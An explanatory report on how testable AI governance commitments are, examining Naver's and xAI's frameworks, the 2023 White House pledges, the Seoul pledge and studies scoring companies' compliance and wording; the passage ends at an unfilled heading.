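# AI governance commitments: which have measurable tests and which do not

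## What makes a commitment testable

An AI governance commitment is a public statement by a company, government or standards body that it will do or refrain from doing something to limit the harm AI systems cause. Such statements have multiplied since September 2023, when the AI developer Anthropic published the first company policy on catastrophic risks from its own models. Sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such policies, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Legislators in the European Union and California have since attached legal duties to these policies.

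A commitment is testable if an outsider with the right access could determine whether it was kept. AI governance commitments range from those with a date and a number to slogans, which are worded so that no observable conduct would count as breaking them.

Under the first definition, a promise to run a certain test every six months is testable even if the company keeps its logs private, because anyone with the logs could check whether it ran the test. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, states in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models. An investigator could read every email in the company and still be unable to show that this was false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line in its scoring of the twelve company policies for the research group SaferAI.

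### Who writes the promises, and whom they bind

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Company framework | A developer, about its own most capable models | The developer, by its own choice unless a law adds a penalty |
| Joint pledge | Governments and companies, often around a summit | The signatories, through their reputation |
| Law | A legislature | Every company within its scope |
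| Code of practice | A regulator, or experts it convenes, to spell out a law | Companies that sign it to show that they comply with the law |
| Standard | A standards body | Organisations that adopt it, or whose customers or regulators insist on it |
| National strategy | A government | The government itself, and only politically |

A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to supply a framework. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Much of what both laws require in practice therefore depends on how a company words its own framework.

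### Four questions

A testable commitment specifies a level of danger or performance, who tests for it, and when. It also specifies what the company must do once a model reaches that level, and the consequences of a breach.

The first question is what threshold a commitment sets, meaning the level of capability, risk, computing power or performance at which it starts to require something. Microsoft gave a full answer in one part of its framework. Any model whose pre-training used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) goes through a first round of checks, and anyone with the training records could work out whether a model is over the line. Microsoft gave a partial answer on weapons. A model can reach the framework's "high" level by giving "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science degree, in developing and delivering a known chemical,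 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This specifies the person and the task, but not how much help is meaningful. An empty answer relies on an undefined adjective. Stelling and colleagues found companies describing the risk they would accept with words like "severe" or "acceptable", without stating any condition that would satisfy or violate them.

An evaluation is the test or structured judgement that decides whether a model has reached the threshold. A fully specified commitment names the test, its date and a tester whom the company cannot silence. None of the twelve companies made one, since all scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Microsoft again met part of the standard by promising to repeat its deeper assessments at least every six months, but it promised to involve outside experts only "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's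 commitment became less testable when it replaced the fixed schedule in its first framework with "regular" evaluations, which could be a month or two years apart.

The next element is the trigger, the rule for what must happen once a model reaches the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such rules as "if-then commitments", and a complete one specifies both the "if" and the "then". For example, a company could promise to withhold any model that passes a given weapons test unless attempts to trick it out of its safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time. Stelling and colleagues use that 1% to illustrate a measurable safeguard, and found no company that had set one. Amazon's commitment was partial. If a model crosses a critical threshold, its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards", which commits them to act but doesn't specify how. xAI wrote that it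 "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave the system running in every case without breaking its commitment.

A commitment is enforced when someone who can penalize the company checks whether it is kept. SB 53 comes closest to this, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, promised annual external audits of its compliance, but the audits carry no penalty. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for a roughly annual outside review, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If a company promises only to review its own compliance, the commitment has no enforcement.

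### One precise clause: Naver's quarterly check

Naver, the South Korean search and shopping company, made one of the most precise commitments in the twelve frameworks. In its June 2024 AI Safety Framework, it committed to evaluating its frontier models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold (Naver, 2024). SaferAI gave the framework 10% overall but 90% for evaluation frequency, on which most of the other companies scored 10% or less.

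The weighting explains part of that gap. The total score is split equally among four dimensions. Monitoring capabilities account for 40% of one half of one dimension, and evaluation frequency makes up a quarter of those marks, so it is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 1.25%, of the total. The clause earned Naver about one of its ten points. But the framework would still have scored poorly under a different weighting, as the four questions show.

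Naver's sixfold figure triggers an earlier test, but it is not a threshold for danger. Naver was concerned about loss of control, which it defined as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and it named no measurable warning sign short of that outcome. It also did not say which measure of performance had to increase sixfold. A model that scores 20% on an exam cannot improve that much, because the scale stops at 100%. Naver suggested that the amount of computing "can serve as an indicator", which would make the figure meaningful, but it did not commit to using it.

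Naver's framework gives a schedule for evaluations but not the other details needed to test the commitment. Naver named three datasets, built around Korean culture and society, that it applies to its HyperCLOVA X models, but it tied none of them to loss of control. It did not promise outside replication or publication of results. The framework's table and the press release announcing the policy both state a three-month cycle without qualification, but the text accompanying the table reads "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly", so Naver could miss an evaluation without breaking a promise.

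Naver wrote a fairly firm trigger for misuse. It sorted systems by purpose (general or special, with biochemical weaponisation as the example of a special use) and by their need for safety guardrails (low or high). Naver will release a general-purpose system with a high need only after taking further safety measures. For a special-purpose system with a high need, the instruction is "Do not deploy AI systems". But Naver gave no criterion for telling a high need from a low one, so it has to make the decisive judgement before the rule applies. It wrote no trigger for loss of control, the risk that the quarterly check was meant to catch, and set no condition for halting the development of a model, as opposed to its release.

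Enforcement stayed inside the company. A working group would choose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee would make the final decision. SaferAI gave this arrangement a fair score of 90% for board oversight, but a board cannot replace someone outside the company.

The quarterly clause was testable, at least if read literally, because an auditor with access to Naver's records could have counted the evaluations in a given year. The auditor could not have determined whether any result was bad or, if one was, what Naver owed the public.

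Naver (2026) dropped the three-month cycle, the sixfold rule and the loss-of-control category from version 2.0 of the framework, published on 7 July 2026. The new text concerns services such as Naver's shopping agent more than the models underneath them. For the highest risk level, it replaces the 2024 matrix's refusal to deploy with an impact assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards. Naver's reasons for the shift include the growing practice of combining several models in one service and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Naver does not explain why it removed the schedule.

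### Measurable, demanding, enforced, effective

A commitment can be precise and measurable but still weak. Under Naver's clause, the company could have run its check every quarter and released the model the next day, whatever the check found. Similarly, if a developer sets an exact capability threshold far above anything its models will soon reach, its commitment is measurable but doesn't require it to change anything in the near term.

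A commitment can also be demanding but have nobody to enforce it. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Pausing would be expensive for a company competing at the frontier, but under the framework, Microsoft's own executives or their delegates decide whether the mitigation is good enough. Detecting a breach does not ensure a penalty either. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards, outsiders could see that it had not followed its commitment to share evaluation results.

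Whether a company kept a promise is a separate question from whether the promise changed what it did. If Naver already tested its models every quarter before June 2024, it could have kept its promise by carrying on as before. Checking that a company kept a promise requires the promise and a record of what the company did. Checking that the promise had an effect also requires some idea of what the company would have done without it, which is much harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, but even a perfect record would not show that the commitments caused the companies' behavior.

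### The argument over precise wording

The best reason companies have for writing loose commitments is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of catastrophic failure in frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares frontier AI with aviation. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no such history, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen.

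Developers can easily measure computing power, but it is a poor proxy for danger. Better algorithms can give a small model a dangerous capability, and a very large model may be harmless. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, because these are more closely related to harm than a count of operations and easier to assess than the probability of a disaster. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on these grounds, saying they allow flexibility while the understanding of risk is still at an early stage.

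Flexibility also helps when tests become outdated. A company that commits to a number today may find next year that the test behind it no longer tracks the danger, and a rigid commitment would then oblige it to work on the wrong things. Lawyers also worry that a detailed public promise creates liability. SB 53 adds to that worry because a company can be fined for violating its own framework, which makes a vague framework safer to publish than an exact one.

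But if the wording is loose enough, nobody can tell whether the company kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues answer the concern about liability by arguing that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

Precise wording also lets readers see when a company weakens a commitment. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". The loosening of this threshold is visible because the earlier version included a number. If that version had been vague, readers would have had no way to detect a later change in how the company applied it.

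Competition makes vague commitments more harmful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can move faster than its rivals while claiming to honour similar commitments, which puts pressure on them to match it. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose brief explains why thresholds are hard to set, warns that without them decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc.

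Outside auditing partly avoids the dispute, because an auditor can hold a company to account by examining what it does, even if it has made no firm public promise. The auditor still needs a written criterion to audit against.

The immaturity of risk measurement excuses some vagueness and explains why no company has stated the probability of catastrophe that it would accept. But companies do not need better risk measurement to name a test date, let an outside evaluator publish, or specify who has the power to stop a release. Naver named a test date in 2024 without any advance in the science of risk. The EU's code of practice also requires precision about capabilities. Signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but they choose the tiers themselves.

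## The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven American AI companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. These were the first major commitments that leading AI developers had made to a government. The White House's three-page text of the promises, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sets no deadlines or numerical standards, but some of its clauses describe an action concretely enough for an outsider to check.

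| | Promise | Most concrete part of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team models, using people inside and outside the company | Draw on independent experts for every major release, and cover five listed areas of risk |
| 2 | Share information on risks with companies and governments | Set up or join a forum for shared safety standards |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights | Limit access by job function, detect insider threats, store weights securely |
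| 4 | Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty |
| 5 | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Mark the content and provide a tool that detects it |
| 6 | Report publicly on models | Publish safety evaluations, limitations and results of adversarial tests for significant releases |
| 7 | Prioritise research on societal risks | None: companies "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children |
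| 8 | Use frontier AI on society's greatest challenges | Support research, training for students and workers, and public understanding |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chatbot start-up Inflection signed the pledges in July 2023. In September the administration announced eight more signatories: Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, the data-analysis company Palantir, the data-labelling company Scale AI, and the model developers Cohere and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

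The July promises that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier but included no measure of power. A company that released a model equal to GPT-4 had no obligations for it under those promises, and a small developer that never caught up would have had no models in scope. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. This brought in smaller developers but still exempted any new model weaker than a company's best.

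### Red-teaming, weights and watermarks

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can go wrong. The companies promised a red-teaming regime for "all major public releases" within scope, regardless of how dangerous the system was. The testers would include independent experts, but each company would choose its own, and the text set no minimum number of experts or amount of testing time. The companies also promised to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. An auditor could check whether a company had looked at self-replication at all, but could hardly establish whether the company had given it significant attention.

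The red-teaming commitment specifies no test result that would block a release. A company could discover that its model helped people make a pathogen, release it anyway, and still have kept the commitment. The preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, but none of the eight commitments makes safety a condition of release. In September, the White House described the testing as taking place before release, but the commitment itself only implies this.

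The third commitment concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs required it, which an auditor could check by reviewing the role of each person with access. They also promised to detect insider threats with a program as strong as the one guarding their most valuable trade secrets. An auditor could check that too, but only against the company's own practice, so a company with poor security everywhere would pass. Companies also had to store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", which an auditor has no way to measure. The text neither required anyone to test the defences nor specified what a company must do after a theft.

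Marking AI-generated content is the easiest of the three to test from outside. Anyone with an account can generate an image, look for the mark and run the company's detection tool on it. The pledge covers audio and images but not written text. It is unusually specific about what the mark must contain, which is an identifier for the service or model but not for the user, and about what is exempt, such as the default voices of AI assistants. The word "robust" is the weak point, because the pledge sets no rate at which a mark must survive cropping or compression. The pledge also sets no deadline. It applies to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a company could postpone marking for as long as development continued.

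Companies faced no penalty beyond embarrassment for breaching any of the eight commitments. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration did not later create a way to monitor compliance.

### Scoring sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of whether the companies kept their commitments. The paper, by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the White House text. It applies all 30 to each of the 16 signatories, for a total of 480 judgements.

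They relied on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, model cards and policies, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find documents that their manual search had missed. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

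Two of the researchers independently scored every pair of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where they differed. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, even though the team had already split the pledges into small pieces. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges' ambiguous wording, and some to how much detail each company published.

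OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, followed by Amazon and Meta at 67%. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 37%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The overall average is 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the study. The paper in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, has 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 53.3% figure is better to use because it corresponds to a whole number of points, 256 out of 480.

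| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |

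The high score for marking content is mostly an artefact of the scoring. Eight of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them all four points by default. Those 32 points make up an eighth of all the points in the study. The other eight companies still averaged about 84%, the best result for any commitment, and only Apple among them scored zero.

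The average score for weight security depends on how Palantir is counted. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, so their detailed scoring table gives it all three points by default. This produces the 22.9% average in the paper's results and leaves ten companies at zero. The abstract instead counts Palantir as scoring zero, which lowers the average to 17% and leaves eleven companies at zero. Neither treatment is satisfactory, because the commitment had little to do with Palantir's business. Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should tailor such pledges to the kind of company making them.

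Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information with others and belonged to a forum that circulated information on risks. Those two points account for only 6.7 percentage points of the gap of almost 34 between members and non-members.

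### From a vague promise to a yes or no

For the promise to detect insider threats, for example, Wang and colleagues turned the White House's phrase "robust insider threat detection program" into a criterion that gives a company a point if it implements such a program for its models or AI services. They then looked for a public document showing that it did.

Anthropic was the only company to earn the point through evidence, because its catastrophic risk policy indicated that it had an insider risk program. Meta scored zero because the researchers did not accept its stated intention to set one up as proof that it had. Salesforce also scored zero because, although it sells insider threat detection to customers, it had not shown that it used the service to protect its own AI systems.

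This criterion drops the original promise's word "robust" and its comparison with the company's trade secrets, so even a weak program counts. But it also requires published evidence, which the White House had not asked for here.

Elsewhere the researchers had to interpret the pledges. For "protecting children", they looked for work against child sexual abuse material, such as a partnership with the child-safety group Thorn. Checking how companies supervise young children who talk to chatbots would have been just as faithful to the text. The researchers also credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for its partnerships, although Wang and colleagues note that its end-to-end encryption keeps child sexual exploitation on its platforms from being detected.

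The researchers applied a stricter test to the promise to share information, counting only what companies shared beyond their public disclosures. Meta considered this promise kept because it had published material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The test for helping citizens understand AI was stricter still. It required a lasting program that covered the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and none of the 16 companies had one. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. By contrast, every company satisfied the promise to join a safety forum by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

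Wang and colleagues did not always apply their criteria evenly. A company was supposed to earn the point for red-teaming coverage only if it had tested all the listed risks. The researchers denied Meta the point because they found no evidence of tests for self-replication or tool use. They gave Anthropic the point, but their justification mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, without mentioning self-replication or tool use.

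None of these readings is unreasonable, but different ones could have raised or lowered a company's score by several points without any change in what the company did. The rankings near the top are therefore fragile, because OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI's 21-indicator lead over Apple is much too large for a few disputed readings to erase.

### Silence counted as failure

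A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that they found a breach. The scores measure disclosure, and how much they reveal about conduct depends on the promise.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and give several reasons for it. The companies made their promises publicly and prominently and say they support transparency, so the researchers think it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. Because the scores rely on companies' own documents, each company can also raise its score by publishing more. On most points, at least one company had already disclosed enough to earn the credit, which suggests that others could do so without much harm.

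A company with a low score would probably reply that it had never promised to publish most of this. Only the sixth commitment is mainly about public reporting. Companies also have good reason not to publish details of how they guard their model weights, since those details would help a thief. They may not be free to disclose what they have shared with governments or competitors. The researchers concede these points and accept that a company may have kept its promises without leaving public evidence.

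The companies' reply is strong on weight security. OpenAI scored zero for detecting insider threats, but the source listed for that score is a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The headline suggests that the company was at least building such a program, but the study's rules excluded press reports. Meta and Stability AI let the public download the weights of the flagship models that the researchers scored. The pledge covers only unreleased weights, so it stopped applying to those models once they were released. The eleven zeros are therefore very weak evidence of how well companies guard their weights.

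The reply is weaker for bug bounties. A bounty has to reach outside researchers to work, so a company has little reason to hide that it has one, even if participation is by invitation. Eight companies scored zero here, and many of them probably had no bounty that covered their AI systems.

It is weakest for public reporting, because there the companies promised to publish. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for reporting safety evaluations that addressed severe risks, such as help with weapons. Even so, the July signatories had promised reports only on models more powerful than the 2023 frontier, and Microsoft could argue that Phi-4, the small model on which the researchers scored it, was not one of them. It could also say that it had nothing to report because it had run no such evaluation, although that would be an awkward defence for a company that had made a safety pledge.

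The method can also make a company look better than it is. A company could earn a point by publishing a description of a safeguard, and nobody checked whether the safeguard worked or whether staff used it. Half of Palantir's 14 points in the scoring table came by default, for models it did not make. A company's score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of its conduct.

An earlier inquiry used a different method and reached similar results. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing, public reporting and the reporting of flaws by outsiders. Her inquiry supports the later findings only modestly, because she too relied largely on what the companies chose to tell her.

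The researchers propose that each company publish a report six months after signing, setting out what it had done about each promise and, ideally, what it would not have done otherwise. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. Such reports would not replace an auditor, but they would make a company's silence about a promise much easier to interpret, because the company would have agreed to report on it.

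### After the change of administration

The Biden administration presented the pledges as "an important bridge to government action". The main action that followed was an October 2023 executive order on AI that placed mandatory requirements on some developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not cancel the pledges. The pledges were the companies' own, and the administration had no monitoring program to shut down. The text is now on an archived government website under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

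It is hard to tell whether the pledges still apply. In the White House text, the companies "intend" them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text does not specify whose regulations count, how much they must cover, or who decides. This wording would support a company's argument that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has already released it from promises about testing and reporting. It would also support a critic's reply that the pledges were made to the US federal government, and that Congress has passed no law to replace them.

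## The Seoul pledge and the twelve company frameworks

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to choose for themselves, and publish, the level of danger at which they would have to hold a model back. The White House pledges, which began ten months earlier, included no such level.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledge, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the central one, each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". It must also check whether a model has crossed a threshold, monitor how close it is, explain how it chose the threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or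 system at all". The signatories also reaffirmed the substance of the eight White House promises as current best practice.

A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which amounts to a call for testable commitments. Much of the remaining wording makes such assessment harder. Companies may define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, and each company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the commitments on assessing risks during training, using outside evaluations and involving home governments. The pledge contains no penalties and assigns nobody to check compliance. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must publicly announce and explain the change.

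### Who published

The companies had to publish their frameworks before the AI summit in Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), the British government added the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, sorts them as follows.

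| What the signatory published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A different kind of document (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a safety framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

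xAI had only a draft ready at the deadline and published its final text on 20 August 2025, six months late. Publishing on time did not settle the matter either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published its framework a week before the deadline.

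Sources disagree about Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. METR and SaferAI both list it as unpublished. The institute reversed its entry in July 2026, when its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, found that Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework, so the count of twelve stands. The index also found no framework at DeepSeek or Alibaba, neither of which had signed the Seoul pledge.

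### What the frameworks contain

METR checked the twelve policies in December 2025 for nine common elements.

| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
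| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere has four. The missing elements correspond to the parts of the Seoul pledge that would be most burdensome for a company. Every policy describes safeguards and some form of oversight, but a third set no condition for halting development. The three policies without capability thresholds do not necessarily break the pledge, since it allows other kinds of threshold.

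METR's count records whether a framework includes an element, so a vague clause counts as much as an exact one. For example, Naver's internal working group and G42's annual external audit both count as accountability.

### Scoring the wording

The SaferAI study assesses how much each clause commits a company to do. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, making 780 judgements in all. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four dimensions: risk identification (how a company finds dangers), analysis and evaluation (how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk), treatment (its safeguards), and governance (who decides and who checks).

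Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment with sparse detail, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The top marks require comprehensive detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
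|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
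| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best clause on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is the most useful, because it adds up the highest mark that any company earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company could triple the median score by copying its competitors' best published clauses. It would reach 75% in governance, because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to set up a risk committee or an internal audit. It would reach only 39% in analysis and evaluation, because on many points nobody has written a good clause to copy. Low governance marks therefore look like a choice, but gaps in the science partly explain the low marks for analysis and evaluation.

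The 54% figure probably overstates how easy the improvement would be. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best clause comes from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leading in capability, and a promise to restrain dangerous models is easier to make if a company isn't close to building one. Some of those clauses come from G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, and no other company scored above 25% on that criterion.

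### The weakest areas

No company scored above 25% for its overall risk tolerance, the maximum risk it says it will accept. A full statement would give both a severity and a probability, for example a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. Some frameworks give a severity, but none combines it with a numerical probability. xAI's August 2025 text focuses on requests that could lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it describes the acceptable chance only as less than "foreseeable and non-trivial".

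Companies scored even lower on committing to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. Nine of the twelve scored zero, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the company later removed that clause.

Independent checking is almost as rare. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. External review was somewhat more common, largely because of G42 and Anthropic. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%, because most companies that addressed the subject described research they hoped to do.

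### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, so a careless company that promises a lot can outscore a careful one that publishes little. They also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. They accept that reasonable people could score the same passage differently.

Some of the marks look odd. xAI's statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", quoted earlier as an untestable promise, helped earn it 50% for leadership commitment to managing risk. xAI also got 50% on halting development, the joint highest mark, for saying it "may" shut down a system. Microsoft promised to pause if it could not mitigate a risk, but was among the eight companies with 25% or less. METR's count is closer to the text, because it omits xAI from the companies with a condition for halting development.

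The rankings also depend on what an assessor counts. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit. The watchdog site AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Several of the scored texts are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Google DeepMind, Meta, Naver and xAI have also replaced theirs. The study is best used as a record of how companies worded their promises in 2025.

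### xAI's numbers

xAI's framework deserves a closer look because it relied on numbers more than most of the others. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated on the day of the Seoul deadline, listed public tests with a threshold beside each. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, the threshold read "X% (e.g. 15%)". The draft gave the average expert virologist's score as 22.1% and the best language model's as 35.4%. A real limit of 15% would therefore have required xAI to hold its public model's score well below what other models could already achieve.

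Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds on cyber evaluations in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework of August 2025 left the thresholds out. This was not a clear breach, because the draft gave its figures as examples and deferred the real thresholds to "a future version".

The wording changed too. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions:

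| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Warning law enforcement of an imminent threat | Notify "immediately" | "May notify", if xAI determines that it is warranted |
| Outside red-teaming of safeguards | A commitment to external tests | xAI "may" show outside teams unredacted versions of what it publishes |
| Usual verb for planned actions | "Would" | "May" |

These changes affect how to judge the release of Grok 4 without a model card. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) covered the omission for Fortune in July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the same day as the final framework. Under the August text, it would be hard to call the release a breach of xAI's commitment to share evaluation results, because the text lists benchmark results among the things that xAI "may publish".

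xAI's August framework nevertheless set two numerical limits. xAI (2025) said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test. Anyone with the results could tell whether a model had passed. Stelling and colleagues report that no company specified a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, which seems to conflict with the first limit.

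### Do the limits measure the danger?

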